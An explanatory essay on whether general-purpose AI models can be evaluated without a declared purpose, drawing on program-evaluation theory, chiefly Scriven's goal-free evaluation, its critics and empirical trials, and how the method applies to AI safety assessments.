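# Can a general-purpose AI system be evaluated without a specified purpose?

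## What an evaluation consists of, and two meanings of purpose

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can do many kinds of task and that companies can build into many products. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. Developers, governments and independent researchers test these models for the harm they may cause, and use the results to decide, for example, whether to release a model and what safeguards to add. An engineer who tests a child's car seat knows how people will use it, but nobody knows in any detail how people will use a general-purpose model. It is therefore unclear how far one can assess the model's safety without first stating a use. The question is in one respect older than AI, because professional evaluators of schools, clinics and aid programmes have disagreed since 1972 over whether to judge a programme by its stated goals or by whatever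 effects it has.

### General-purpose models and the systems around them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose AI as models or systems that can perform a variety of tasks, whereas narrow AI performs one task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. The distinction is a matter of degree. The report counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to related tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact.

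Generality comes from the way developers train these models. They first expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, so that it picks up broad patterns, and then refine it with further training. Nobody has to list the tasks that the finished model will perform. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) accordingly defines general AI to cover uses "both intended and unintended by developers". The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of a single system that offers medical advice, checks computer code for vulnerabilities and generates photos. It concludes that such breadth makes it harder to anticipate the relevant uses, identify risks and test how a system will behave in real circumstances.

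Most people use models only as part of an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a model that processes text, images and audio. ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. A system may also include a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers, and software that lets the model plan and use tools.

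These additions matter to an evaluator because they change what an AI system can do. A filter may stop an answer that the model alone would give, and a web browser may let a system carry out what the model alone could only describe. Xia and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. A good score for the model that recognises objects during parking does not show that the car is safe, since the car also has to manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles. Evaluators call whatever they are evaluating the *evaluand*, and in AI they need to say each time whether it is a model or a system.

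One company may build a customer-service chatbot on a model that another company trained. The chatbot has a *declared purpose*, a use or objective that its maker or deployer states for it. The underlying model has none, or one so broad that it rules out very little. Two people can disagree about whether "the AI" has a purpose just because one means the chatbot and the other means the model.

### The four steps of an evaluation

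Michael Scriven, a philosopher who helped to found evaluation as a discipline, defined it in his essay *The Unruly Logic of Evaluation* as the process of determining the merit, worth or significance of something. This requires more than measurement. *Evaluation: Future Tense* (Scriven, 2001) describes the difference as one between "What's so?" and "So what?". If a model answers 80% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, that is a finding about what is so, but the score alone does not establish whether the result is good, bad or alarming.

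Ozeki, Coryn and Schröter (2019), in *Evaluation logic in practice*, set out the reasoning that leads from one to the other in four steps:

1. Establish criteria.
2. Set standards.
3. Measure performance on the criteria and compare it with the standards.
4. Synthesise the results into a judgement of value.

Fournier (1993), in *Reasoning in Evaluation*, calls this kind of reasoning the general logic of evaluation, which all approaches share, and distinguishes it from the working logic, which is how each approach fills in the details. Evaluators who disagree about whether stated goals matter can therefore all be following the same four steps. They differ on where the criteria and standards should come from.

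Suppose a school district has tried a new reading programme in six schools for a year, and its board must now decide whether to buy the programme for every school.

The criteria are the properties that make a reading programme a good one. Scriven describes this step as unpacking the idea of a good thing of its kind, and notes that it often takes specialist knowledge. Knowing what a clinic is does not tell anyone what equipment a good clinic needs, and the list changes as medicine changes. Clinton and Hattie (2024), in *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation*, quote Scriven asking who would want their children taught by a method half as effective as another, no more fun and no cheaper. The question suggests effectiveness, enjoyment and cost as initial criteria for a reading programme. A teacher might add the time the programme takes away from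 other subjects. The publisher's stated goal may cover only one of these, or none. Owen, in *Evaluation Fundamentals*, gives the example of comparing breakfast cereals by their fibre, fat, sugar and sodium. The evaluator chose those criteria based on a view of what matters in a cereal, without any manufacturer having to state the cereal's purpose.

A standard is the level on a criterion that counts as good enough. Scriven's examples are a mark of 85% for an A, and a rule that a fire extinguisher must stand within five feet of each machine operator. The board might require pupils on the new programme to gain at least three months more in reading age than pupils on the old one, at no more than $40 a pupil. Neither figure follows from its criterion, so somebody has to choose each one and be able to defend the choice.

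Measurement is the most familiar step. The district tests pupils in the six schools and in six similar ones at the start and end of the year, asks the pupils how they liked the lessons, and adds up the invoices. Suppose the district finds that pupils in the first six schools gained four months more than the others, the cost is $35, pupils like the new lessons about as much as the old, and teachers have been dropping half an hour of science a week to fit the new lessons in.

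The board then has to combine these four findings into one judgement. Scriven calls this the synthesis problem and ranks it among the great methodological problems peculiar to evaluation. The board can set a bar, a minimum that eliminates any candidate that falls below it, however well the candidate does elsewhere. It can also weight each criterion by how much it matters, though Scriven warns that weights are extremely difficult to justify. The reading programme clears both of the board's bars. But nobody set a standard for lost science, so the board must now decide how much science a month of reading is worth, which test results can't determine.

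The synthesis may need to *rank* evaluands or *grade* them. Ranking puts them in order, while grading places each in a category, such as "acceptable", whose meaning does not depend on the other evaluands. Scriven insists that neither can replace the other, because the best of a set may be poor and the worst may be superb. For example, if a developer shows that a new AI model gives fewer harmful answers than the previous one, this ranks the two models but does not establish whether either is safe enough.

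Julian King, a practising evaluator, argues in *Criteria and standards* that people should agree on criteria and standards before anyone gathers evidence. Otherwise they may collect data on the wrong thing, or shift the standard once they see who stands to lose by it. King allows that this agreement has to be less detailed in fast-moving settings, which matters a good deal for AI.

Evaluators follow this logic less consistently than the textbooks suggest. When Ozeki and colleagues surveyed members of the American Evaluation Association, about 72% did not know the four-step logic. Many used its steps anyway. About 82% said they identify criteria and 75% said they reach an evaluative conclusion, but only about 61% said they set performance standards.

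### Purpose of the programme, purpose of the evaluation

The word "purpose" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. The reading programme has a purpose declared by its publisher, perhaps to bring pupils who have fallen behind up to the level expected for their age. The evaluation has its own purpose, which is to help the board decide whether to buy the programme. Patton (2008), in *Intended Uses of Findings*, compares the two, calling the specification of an evaluation's intended uses "evaluation's equivalent of program goal setting". Yet in a follow-up study of 20 evaluations of federal health programmes, Patton's team found that none of the people they interviewed had carefully considered the intended use before the findings arrived.

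Many evaluations involve both kinds of purpose together. Patton gives the example of a school district where an evaluation of D.A.R.E., a drug-education programme, finds no effect on pupils' drug use, and the school board stops funding the programme. The programme's declared purpose supplies the criterion, drug use. The evaluation's purpose is to inform the board's decision about funding.

Yet either purpose can change while the other stays the same. Evaluators distinguish *formative* evaluation, which aims to improve a thing during its development, from *summative* evaluation, which judges it at a milestone for someone who has to make a decision. In the evaluator Robert Stake's analogy, the cook tasting the soup is formative and the guests tasting it is summative. Clinton and Hattie stress that any test can serve either end, since the difference lies in what people want from the results.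 The publisher of the reading programme could use the district's scores to find the lessons where pupils got stuck, while the board would look at the overall gain and the price. The programme's declared purpose is the same in both cases, but the useful standards are different.

If the publisher withdrew its statement of goals, the board would still have to decide, and it could still judge the programme by its effectiveness, its appeal to pupils and its cost. Scriven points out that people routinely evaluate products against users' needs, without regard to what the makers intended, and proposed in 1972 that programme evaluators likewise work without reference to stated goals. But if the board had no decision to make, the evaluator would struggle to say how large a gain is enough, or what to compare it with. The figure of three months made sense only because somebody was choosing between this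 programme and the old one.

### The same distinction in AI

*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) defines AI evaluation as measuring and anticipating how AI systems behave and affect society "to inform decisions about their use". The definition includes decisions about use, but it does not require the maker to have declared a purpose.

Three kinds of AI evaluation recur in what follows. A *safety assessment* is meant to support a judgement about the harm that a model or system may cause, usually in terms of its probability and severity. A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do when the tester makes it try. A *propensity evaluation* tests what a model tends to do in given circumstances. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado et al., 2026) argues that risk depends on both capabilities and propensities. For example, a system with strong communication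 skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuading people than its skills alone would suggest.

An evaluator can ignore a model's declared purpose and still need a purpose for the evaluation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies tested new models before release in 2025, could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. The companies based the criterion for these tests on a harm that people feared. A list of declared uses would not have helped them find the danger, because no company had declared weapons development as a use.

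The evaluators did, however, need to know that the decision was about release. The implications of a finding like "We could not rule it out" depend on the decision being made. If a company is about to offer a model to the public, novices with bad intentions will get access, so an inconclusive result is a reason to add safeguards. The same result would be a much weaker reason if the company were deciding whether to let a dozen of its own biologists use the model in a locked laboratory. The decision also determined what had to be evaluated, because a company choosing safeguards needs to know what the model does without them and then what the whole system does with them.

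Some AI evaluations still need a declared use, because the decision they inform involves one. If a hospital is considering a system for drafting discharge letters, the purpose of its evaluation is to find out how accurate the system is at that task, and a weapons test would be almost no help. Burden and colleagues observe that developers and regulators who ask whether a system is safe to deploy, and organisations that ask whether it can automate a particular task, both use the term "capability evaluation". Some of the dispute over whether evaluation requires a declared purpose probably comes from this shared label, since people could easily generalise from cases like the hospital's, where a use must be specified, to all evaluations.

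Evaluating propensities may also depend on a system's use, though less obviously. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides test items for 28 propensities, including risk aversion and cooperativeness, on a scale from −3 to +3. It adopts a measurement model from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues in which each item has a lower and an upper bound, and a system responds as desired when its propensity falls between them. More of a capability generally means better performance, but a system can have too much or too little of a propensity, and the right range differs from item to item. A degree of caution that suits a system checking drug doses could make the same system useless for suggesting plots to a novelist. If so, a standard for caution needs some account of the task, even where a test of caution does not. The argument has limits, since it is hard to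 think of an ordinary task that would call for a tendency to deceive the user.

Some critics go much further and hold that safety depends entirely on context. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. The release decisions of 2025 suggest that at least one criterion and at least one useful measurement do not need a declared use. They do not settle whether the same is true of standards or synthesis, or of harms that are harder to name in advance than a biological weapon. Which of the four steps needs a declared use, and what could replace it?

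## How goal-free evaluation works and why it was proposed

*Goal-based evaluation* judges a programme by how far it achieves its stated goals, so the declared purpose supplies both the criteria and the standard. The practice owes much to Ralph Tyler, an American educationist who led the evaluation of the Eight-Year Study, a large experiment with secondary school curricula in the 1930s. Florida Gulf Coast University's *Tyler's Basic Principles* lists the four questions he asked when planning a curriculum: what purposes the school should seek to attain, what experiences are likely to attain them, how the school can organise those experiences, and how it can determine whether it is attaining its purposes. Evaluation answers the fourth question, so the purposes chosen in answer to the first determine what the evaluator looks for.

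Tyler linked objectives so closely to teaching and testing that he became known as the father of behavioural objectives, according to the encyclopedia entry *Tyler, Ralph W. (1902–1994)*. A behavioural objective states what a pupil should be able to do at the end of a course. An example is "pupils will read a page of the set book aloud with fewer than five mistakes", which can be tested, unlike "pupils will appreciate literature", which is too vague.

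*Who Needs Goals?* (Youker, Zielinski and colleagues, 2016) reduces goal-based evaluation to four steps: identify the programme's goals, make them measurable, measure performance, and compare it with the goals. Suppose the publisher of the school district's reading programme wants pupils who have fallen behind to catch up. The evaluator turns this into an objective, say that 60% of the pupils who start the year behind will have caught up by June. Tests in September and June show that 64% did, so the evaluator reports a success. Because no goal concerned science, the evaluator has no reason to look for the lost science lessons or to mention them.

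When evaluators judge a programme by its stated goals, whoever wrote the goals has already decided what matters, and the evaluators only have to answer the factual question of whether the programme met them. Youker and colleagues quote three later evaluation theorists, Mark, Henry and Julnes, who thought that early evaluators closed off debate about side effects that might bear on a programme's worth, because they never asked which outcomes deserved study and why. Ernest House, who may have carried out the first modern goal-free evaluation, wrote in 1974 that evaluators underrate the "warmth and security" of a goal list until they try to do without one.

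In the 1960s, the evaluators Lee Cronbach, Robert Stake and Scriven argued that checking whether goals were met was only part of the job. Stake said evaluators were also responsible for looking for side effects, but none of the three yet proposed ignoring the goals altogether.

### Seventy educational products

Scriven proposed goal-free evaluation after helping to rate about 70 educational products in 1970 and 1971. In *Pros and Cons about Goal-Free Evaluation*, the 1972 essay that introduced the method, he describes how this work led him to think that people were accepting statements of what a product was meant to do as evidence of what it did. He also noticed that one product had reached the top ten with no result at all on its intended outcomes, so its ranking could only have come from effects its makers had not aimed for.

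A strictly goal-based evaluator would have had to call that product a failure. The raters, who had not relied on the goals, thought it one of the best they had seen. Scriven concluded that an evaluator does not need to know the goals and is probably better off not knowing them. One product in 70 is weak evidence that goals usually mislead, but if the raters' judgement was sound, a single case is enough to show that a product can have merit without achieving its goals.

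*Scriven's Goal-Free Evaluation* (Youker, 2024) traces the idea to consumer product testing. Evert Vedung, a Swedish political scientist, reports that several programme evaluators remembered greeting goal-free evaluation with "stunned disbelief". In a 1973 lecture, published as *Program Evaluation, Particularly Responsive Evaluation* (1975), Stake mentions a Swedish colleague's joke that the method should be called "aimless evaluation".

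### The procedure

In *goal-free evaluation*, the evaluator looks for all the actual effects of a programme without knowing or referring to its stated goals. The evaluator tries to find out what the programme is doing "without being cued as to what it is trying to do" (Scriven, quoted in Youker).

In the strict form of the method, the evaluator must be kept from learning the programme's goals. The evaluator comes from outside the programme and has no ties to its managers or funders. A *screener*, who might be an administrative assistant or even the client, acts as an intermediary between the evaluator and the programme's staff and removes any statement of aims from documents before passing them on. Staff are told at the outset not to discuss goals, and the evaluator interrupts them if they start to. Youker and colleagues also had their goal-free evaluators log anything that threatened to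 reveal the goals.

A goal-free evaluator must avoid only information about what a programme's makers intend. For the reading programme, the screener would hold back the publisher's brochure and the "Aims" page of the teachers' manual. The evaluator would still get the lesson plans, timetable and invoices, and could sit in on classes. In *What, How, and Why?*, a comparison of twelve goal-free evaluations, Youker (2019) notes that John Evers, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on the method in 1980, insisted that it is not "fact-free or information-free".

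Next the evaluator forms hypotheses about what the programme might be changing, by watching it and asking people who have been through it what is different now. Ten of the twelve evaluations that Youker compared used loosely structured interviews for this. In the reading programme, an evaluator who spent an hour in a classroom might suspect that pupils are reading more fluently. They might also infer from the timetable that something else has been cut back to make room for the lessons. Parents might mention a child who now reads to a younger brother, or one who has started to complain of headaches on school mornings.

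The evaluator then gathers evidence on each hypothesis. The methods differ little from those of ordinary research, since a reading test works the same way whoever set the goals, but the evaluator has a wider range of things to measure. The goal-based evaluator needed one test, given only to pupils who started the year behind, whereas the goal-free evaluator may want reading scores for everyone, science scores, attendance figures and some account of the teachers' workload.

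After observing a change, the evaluator also has to work out whether the programme caused it. Suppose that science lessons have shrunk in the six schools that use the programme. If they have shrunk just as much in six similar schools that do not use it, perhaps because the state has introduced a new reading test, then the programme is probably not the cause. Stated goals do not help at this stage, because a publisher's intention to raise reading scores is not evidence that its lessons raised them.

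Finally, the evaluator has to judge how good or bad the effects are. A goal-based evaluator would compare them with the goals, but Scriven proposed comparing them with the demonstrated needs of the people the programme affects.

### Needs in place of goals

A need, in Scriven's sense, is something without which a person's life or performance falls below a satisfactory level. People may not want what they need, as when a child with poor eyesight refuses to wear glasses, and they can also want things they do not need. A need is "demonstrated" when the evaluator produces evidence that it exists. If pupils who cannot read fluently by eleven go on to struggle in every other subject, that is evidence of a need, and a programme that gets them reading fluently has met it.

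Goal-free evaluation uses needs for two of the purposes that goals served in the goal-based version. Needs provide criteria, since an effect matters if it helps to meet a need or makes one harder to meet. They also provide at least a rough standard, since an effect is large enough when it brings people up to the satisfactory level. If pupils are two years behind in reading, a gain of one month leaves most of their need unmet, even if the publisher is delighted with it.

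Needs also have an advantage over goals as a standard for evaluation, because evidence can show that a claim about what people need is false. If an evaluator relies on a publisher's honestly stated goal instead, no evidence about pupils could correct that standard, because the goal is whatever the publisher is aiming at.

But somebody has to decide what level is satisfactory and whose needs count. Pupils need to read and to learn some science, and their teachers need evenings free of marking. Evidence can show what happens to people at each level of reading, but it can't by itself show which level is good enough. Evaluators also can't tell from needs alone how to combine the findings when an effect that serves one need damages another. In a goal-free evaluation, the board would find it just as hard to decide how much science a month of reading is worth.

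Some later evaluators have dropped needs altogether. Vedung, in a passage that Youker quotes, calls goals and needs alike a "rhetorical bog" and says that evaluators who bypass it save time for more pressing tasks. Youker takes the same view, and his four principles of goal-free evaluation, first published in 2013, do not mention needs:

1. Identify relevant effects to examine, without referring to goals and objectives.
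2. Identify what occurred, without prompting from goals and objectives.
3. Determine whether what occurred can logically be attributed to the programme.
4. Determine how far the effects are positive, negative or neutral.

The list is easier to follow than Scriven's original, but its first and fourth principles are incomplete. The first directs the evaluator to look for "relevant" effects without specifying what they should be relevant to. The fourth requires the evaluator to judge whether effects are positive or negative but gives no standard for doing so. An evaluator can tell that headaches are bad without a theory of needs, but half an hour less science is harder to classify. In Scriven's version, the evaluator can at least base that judgment on evidence about what these pupils need from their science lessons.

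Youker's first goal-free evaluation, carried out in 2005 under Scriven's supervision, illustrates the difficulty. It included no separate study of needs. At Scriven's suggestion, Youker instead reported the needs the organisation seemed to be trying to address, judging by its actions and their outcomes. But needs inferred this way are nearly the same as the programme's goals. They can't serve as an independent check, because a programme that addressed the wrong needs would still look as if it were addressing the right ones.

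### Blinded, dismissive and goal-free by default

Screening is the best-known feature of the method and the one that puts most people off, but it is optional. Youker distinguishes evaluators who blind themselves to the goals, as Scriven prescribed, from those he calls *goal-dismissive*. A goal-dismissive evaluator does not ask about the goals or refer to them, but takes no precautions against hearing them. If a member of staff mentions that the reading programme is meant to help pupils who are behind, the evaluator treats this as just one more possible outcome to look into. Of the twelve evaluations in Youker's comparison, six used blinding and five were goal-dismissive.

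Several established methods in international development are goal-dismissive, although their users do not always call them goal-free. In *outcome harvesting*, evaluators collect evidence of what has changed and then work backwards to determine whether the programme contributed to it. In *most significant change*, they gather stories from the people affected, and panels choose the changes that seem most important. Youker suspects that goal-dismissive evaluation is now the most common kind of goal-free evaluation. Consumer product testers do not avoid seeing manufacturers' advertisements, and Youker thinks goal-dismissive evaluation resembles their work more closely than the blinded kind does.

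Both forms of goal-free evaluation stop the evaluator from treating goal achievement as the measure of merit. Only blinding also stops the goals from affecting what the evaluator notices, much as a doctor in a drug trial may not know which patients received the drug. The screener is unnecessary if the concern is mainly how merit is measured. If the concern is what the evaluator notices, trying to ignore the goals is a weak substitute for not knowing them, because it is difficult to disregard goals one already knows.

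In a third situation, the evaluator has no goals to hide or disregard. Youker's example is from Kalamazoo, Michigan, where in 2005 anonymous donors paid to make college free for all graduates of the city's public schools but refused to state their goals publicly. Researchers could still ask whether more pupils finished school, went to college and took a degree, or whether families moved into the district. Any study of the scheme had to be goal-free, even if the researchers had never heard of Scriven's method. Youker suspects that most goal-free evaluations in history have been of this kind. An evaluator of a general-purpose AI model is in a similar position.

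### The case against goals

Scriven's best-known argument is that goals cause *tunnel vision*. An evaluator who knows that a programme is meant to improve reading will choose reading tests, ask teachers about reading, and treat the rest of school life as background. Even an honest evaluator may do this, because time is short and they use the goals to decide how to spend it.

Pressure from clients can make this worse. Stake observed in 1973 that an evaluator often gains far more from a favourable report than from an unfavourable one. He knew of nobody who falsified reports, but he knew many evaluators who, consciously or not, emphasised the staff's objectives and the variables most likely to show success. "I often do this myself," he admitted. This is one experienced evaluator's testimony, without figures, but he was not an advocate of goal-free evaluation and was admitting his own fault.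 Screening evaluators from the objectives would prevent them from favouring those objectives, but it would not remove the wish to please whoever is paying.

A second argument comes from the product ratings. Reviewers tend to mistake well-worded intentions for evidence of results, especially when the intentions are admirable. A brochure which explains that a programme "empowers struggling readers" describes a hope, but a tired reviewer with 69 other products to assess may give the programme some credit for it. Withholding the brochure prevents this. This is perhaps the weakest of Scriven's arguments against goals as such, because a careful goal-based evaluator would also demand test results and ignore the brochure's wording. It is still a good reason to take care, and to withhold the brochure if reviewers cannot be relied on to do so.

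Goals are also often a poor standard for evaluation. Youker asks whose goals an evaluator should adopt when the funders, managers, staff and people the programme serves want different things, and what to do when someone wrote the goals in a hurry. The publisher may want struggling readers to catch up, the head teacher may want higher average scores, and the parents may want their children to enjoy books. An evaluator who picks one of these goals makes a judgement about what matters while appearing only to check a fact. Better drafting could make vague goals clear, but it wouldn't resolve this kind of conflict, since each party may already have stated its goal clearly.

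Scriven's remaining argument is that people tend to treat anything called a "side effect" as secondary and examine it less closely. The term means only that the planners were not aiming at the effect, regardless of how large it is or whom it affects. Medicine has examples of both beneficial and harmful side effects. Pfizer developed sildenafil as a heart drug but ended up selling it as Viagra because of an effect it had not been looking for. Thalidomide calmed people and helped them sleep, which is what it was sold for, but it also caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. A report on how well it achieved its declared purpose could have been accurate without warning pregnant women of this danger.

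This last argument seems the strongest, because it would hold even if evaluators were immune to tunnel vision and every programme had clear goals. An effect does the same good or harm to the person affected whether or not anyone intended it. James Popham, an educational evaluator who had himself championed measurable objectives, made a similar point in 1974 using baseball, where the final score is what counts even if a pitcher set out to prevent the other side from scoring at all.

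An evaluator cannot answer some questions without looking at the goals. A foundation that paid for a programme to reduce truancy is entitled to ask whether truancy fell, and a designer testing a theory of teaching has to compare what happened with what the theory predicted. The right approach therefore depends partly on the purpose of the evaluation. Scriven was thinking mainly of people deciding whether to buy, fund or use something, who have little reason to care what its makers intended.

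### Objections and replies

Critics immediately objected that nobody can evaluate without goals, so an evaluator who sets aside the programme's goals must be bringing in personal ones. Marvin Alkin, who directed a centre for the study of evaluation at UCLA, made a version of this objection in a 1972 response, *Wider Context Goals and Goal-Based Evaluators*. Alkin argued that the goal-free evaluator does recognise goals, but broader ones than the programme's specific objectives. Alkin thought such an evaluation was aimed at a different and usually wider audience of decision makers, and that it was an open question whether that audience should come first.

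Scriven answers the charge that evaluators apply their personal goals by saying that the standard comes from the needs of the people affected, which the evaluator has to demonstrate and others can dispute. This partly answers the charge, since an evaluator who dislikes phonics cannot mark the reading programme down for using it without showing that pupils are worse off. But the evaluator still chooses which needs to investigate. The answer is also not available for Vedung's version, which no longer uses needs as the standard.

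Alkin's remark about audiences raises the separate matter of the evaluation's own purpose, which goal-free evaluation was never meant to remove. A school board, a teachers' union and a national ministry could each commission a goal-free study of the same reading programme and reasonably want different effects examined. The board would ask about cost and test scores, and the union about workload. The best way to fill the gap in Youker's first principle may be to count an effect as relevant if it bears on the decision that somebody has to make. On this reading, Alkin was right that some purpose has to guide the search, but it can be the evaluation's purpose rather than the programme's.

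Stake went further with *responsive evaluation*, in which the evaluator begins with the reasons someone commissioned the study, then observes the programme, and only then chooses the value questions and criteria. The programme's objectives become one more component to evaluate, like its textbooks. The evaluator finds out what different audiences care about and reports the programme's successes and failures from their different points of view. Like Scriven, Stake refuses to take the criteria from the stated goals, but he takes them from the concerns of the people around the programme, while Scriven takes them from needs. Stake's approach makes the findings more useful to those people but protects them less if they all overlook the same thing.

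A more practical objection is that screening evaluators from the goals is pointless because anyone can guess them. An evaluator who observes a reading lesson, for example, will suspect that it is meant to teach reading. Scriven did not deny this. As Stake describes the method, the evaluator works in the field and is expected to recognise the goals and accomplishments that are evident there. Such a guess is based on what the programme does, and the evaluator may still find that its main effect is something else. However, a confident guess can narrow the evaluator's attention as much as being told the goals, so that other effects are missed. Screening seems likely to help most where the programme is complicated or its stated goals are not the obvious ones, and to add little where the goals are easy to guess correctly.

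Others have objected that no one can test for every effect. A year of reading lessons might alter children's handwriting, sleep, friendships and eyesight, and even sales at the local bookshop. A list of goals reduces the possible effects to a number that an evaluator can afford to test. But a goal-based evaluator who tests only for those effects ignores the rest, and one who accepts Stake's duty to search for side effects faces the same problem as a goal-free evaluator. The goal-free evaluator can narrow the search by asking what the programme has people do, what they need, and what the client must decide, but may still miss an important effect.

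Goal-free evaluation depends heavily on the skill of the person who designs it. Stake complained that Scriven "designs evaluation studies that perhaps only Mike Scriven is capable of carrying out". Shadish, Cook and Leviton wrote in 1991 that critics widely faulted the method for lacking operations, meaning definite procedures that another evaluator could follow. Youker counts Patton among these critics too. Even Wayne Welch, who used the method in the 1970s, called for better methodology and more applications to give it a fair test. Three decades after proposing it, Scriven called it his most misunderstood contribution to evaluation.

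Youker's principles and checklists are a partial answer, and the goal-dismissive methods have had guidebooks for years. These cover how to keep goals out of the evaluation, whom to interview and how to trace a change back to a cause. They are less help with noticing effects in the first place, which was the step that worried Stake. Two competent evaluators using the same checklist might list different effects at the same school, whereas two goal-based evaluators would at least have started from the same goals. This gives goal-based evaluation an advantage in consistency, though its evaluators can all miss the same effect.

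The last objection is that a goal-free evaluator may overlook the effect the programme was designed to have. Scriven replies that if the programme is achieving its goals, the achievements should show up in a search for effects, and that if they do not show up, they are irrelevant. According to Stake, Scriven argued that a programme has failed if its results are too subtle for an alert evaluator to notice. Stake thought this expected too much of evaluators.

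The reply is convincing for a reading programme, because if an attentive observer can find no effect after a year of lessons, the board should not pay for another. It is much less convincing for effects that are rare or slow. Suppose a vaccine targets a disease that strikes one unvaccinated child in 10,000 each year. An evaluator who follows 500 vaccinated children for a year would expect 0.05 cases even if the vaccine did nothing, so seeing none would be almost no evidence that it worked. The most visible effect would be sore arms. Yet in a country with five million children, a fully effective vaccine would prevent about 500 cases a year, which matters by any ordinary standard. To find the benefit, the evaluator would need to know which disease to look for, and then either study a very large number of children or measure a proxy for protection, such as antibodies in the blood.

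The name of the disease could come from the manufacturer, stating what the vaccine is for, or from a doctor who had never read the label but knew which diseases threatened the children. In partial goal-free evaluation, the evaluator begins without the goals and learns them later. The order matters because an evaluator can't be made to forget a goal. In eleven of the twelve cases that Youker compared, the goal-free evaluation supplemented a goal-based one, which guarded against missing the intended effects. Slides from Western Michigan University (2017) list Stufflebeam, who had responded to Scriven's proposal in 1972, among goal-free evaluators.

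## What trials of goal-free evaluation found, and how far the method transfers to AI

Scriven and his critics argued mostly from principle and their own experience. In 2016, more than forty years after Scriven proposed goal-free evaluation, Youker and colleagues knew of only two research studies of it, both doctoral dissertations. They seem to have missed a third, and they added an experiment of their own.

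### Comparing the two kinds of evaluation

The first comparisons date from 1980. John Evers, whose adviser was Stufflebeam, selected evaluators recommended by leading figures in the field and randomly assigned them to training in either goal-based or goal-free evaluation. Both groups worked from handbooks with checklists, and Evers decided at random which projects each evaluator would visit. The projects' directors then rated the visits and the reports, and their ratings of the two kinds of evaluation did not differ significantly. The goal-free evaluators rated themselves lower than the goal-based evaluators did on parts of the on-site work. Working without goals may have deprived them of some of the "warmth and security" that House described, without making their reports noticeably less useful. But the study could have missed a real difference, so it is weak evidence that the two methods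 are equally good.

*An Empirical, Evaluative Comparison of the Goal-Based and Goal-Free Approaches* (Walsh, 1980) compared two evaluations, one of each kind, run at the same time on a short workshop for health professionals. It judged them on eight standards, including evidence, analysis and reporting. The goal-based evaluation did the job better because its purpose, evidence and analysis fitted together and matched what the task required. The goal-free evaluation was better at raising issues, but it took more time and needed a screener. The study covered only one workshop, and Walsh thought the method of comparison had several faults.

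Youker and colleagues evaluated a one-day course at a summer camp for people with disabilities. Thirty occupational therapy students taught more than 40 camp staff how to feed, dress and move campers, for instance from a wheelchair to a bed. Thirteen social work students evaluated the course, seven in a goal-based team and six in a goal-free one, and their instructor hid the course's goals from the goal-free team. The 30 trainers then read both reports and rated each on 25 pairs of adjectives, such as "useless" and "useful", from −3 to +3.

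The goal-free report averaged 2.00 and the goal-based report 1.91. Youker and colleagues call the difference marginally significant (p = 0.07), but this probably overstates the evidence, because they treated about 750 ratings of each report as separate observations when all of them came from the same 30 people. The difference also depends on 19 ratings of −3, all given to the goal-based report. Without them, its average would be about 2.03, slightly above the goal-free report's. A single reader who hated the goal-based report or misread the scale could have given all 19.

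A week later, 26 of the trainers discussed the reports. Fourteen preferred the goal-based one and nine preferred the goal-free one. Several said they knew how to read a report organised around goals. One trainer had complained in the questionnaire that the goal-free team did not know what the course was meant to emphasise and so dwelt on minor details. Another liked the goal-free report for including things nobody had planned, such as how flexibly the trainers handled a problem with a gait belt (a strap that carers hold to steady a person they are moving).

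The teams' methods differed in ways that matter more here than the ratings do:

| Step | Goal-based team | Goal-free team |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Safety; trainer competence; efficient organisation; comprehensiveness; retention and use of knowledge | Understandable; educational; organised; approachable; flexible; applicable |
| Standards | 13 grading scales, covering all five criteria | One grading scale, for one criterion |
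| Synthesis | Each criterion reported separately, with no overall verdict | Weighted scores added up into one verdict |

Only the goal-based team made safety a criterion. The goal-free team's omission is serious because the course was about feeding and moving people with disabilities, who may choke or fall if staff do it badly. This was one team of six students, and another six might have thought of safety. Still, it shows that evaluators who are free to look for anything may not look for danger. The goal-free team also set a standard for only one of its six criteria, perhaps because standards are easier to write when somebody has already stated what the course should achieve.

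None of these studies tested Scriven's main claim, that goal-free evaluators notice effects that others miss. To test it, researchers would need to know a programme's real effects and count how many each team found. Walsh came closest, by observing that the goal-free approach raised more issues. Youker quotes Scriven saying in 1991 that every pure goal-free evaluation he knew of had found substantial new side effects in a programme already evaluated by its goals. That is encouraging, but it is the inventor's own impression and comes without a count.

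Evaluators have also used the method mostly for small jobs. The twelve evaluations that Youker compared included those of a high school's new history tests, an eight-bed respite service for people with dementia, and a self-help housing scheme in Hawaii. *An Assessment of Goal-Free Evaluation* (Youker and Ingraham, 2013) describes its four cases as relatively small in size, scope and budget. None of the evaluators in Youker's twelve cases recommended using the method alone, and only those at the respite service used it alone. Eleven of the evaluations were meant to help improve a programme, and only four to help someone judge it. Evaluators therefore have almost no experience of relying on goal-free evaluation alone for a decision as consequential as whether to release an AI model.

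### Effects that have not happened yet

Goal-free evaluators look for effects that have already occurred. Youker calls the method "inextricably an outcome evaluation", and in eleven of the twelve cases the evaluators began work during or after the programme. The exception was the camp course, where staff took a test before and after. Even there, the evaluators measured a change that had already happened and did not have to predict one.

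Before a model's release, testers can observe what it writes when they prompt it, but not what its release will do to people. They may find, for example, that it writes convincing fraudulent emails, even if no one has declared fraud as a use. But to estimate the harm, they have to predict how many fraudsters would use the model, how much better its emails would be than the ones fraudsters already send, and how many more people would lose money as a result. The evaluator of the reading programme could compare six schools that had the programme with six that did not. No such comparison is possible before a model's release, so an evaluator cannot follow Youker's third principle and work out whether what occurred was due to the model.

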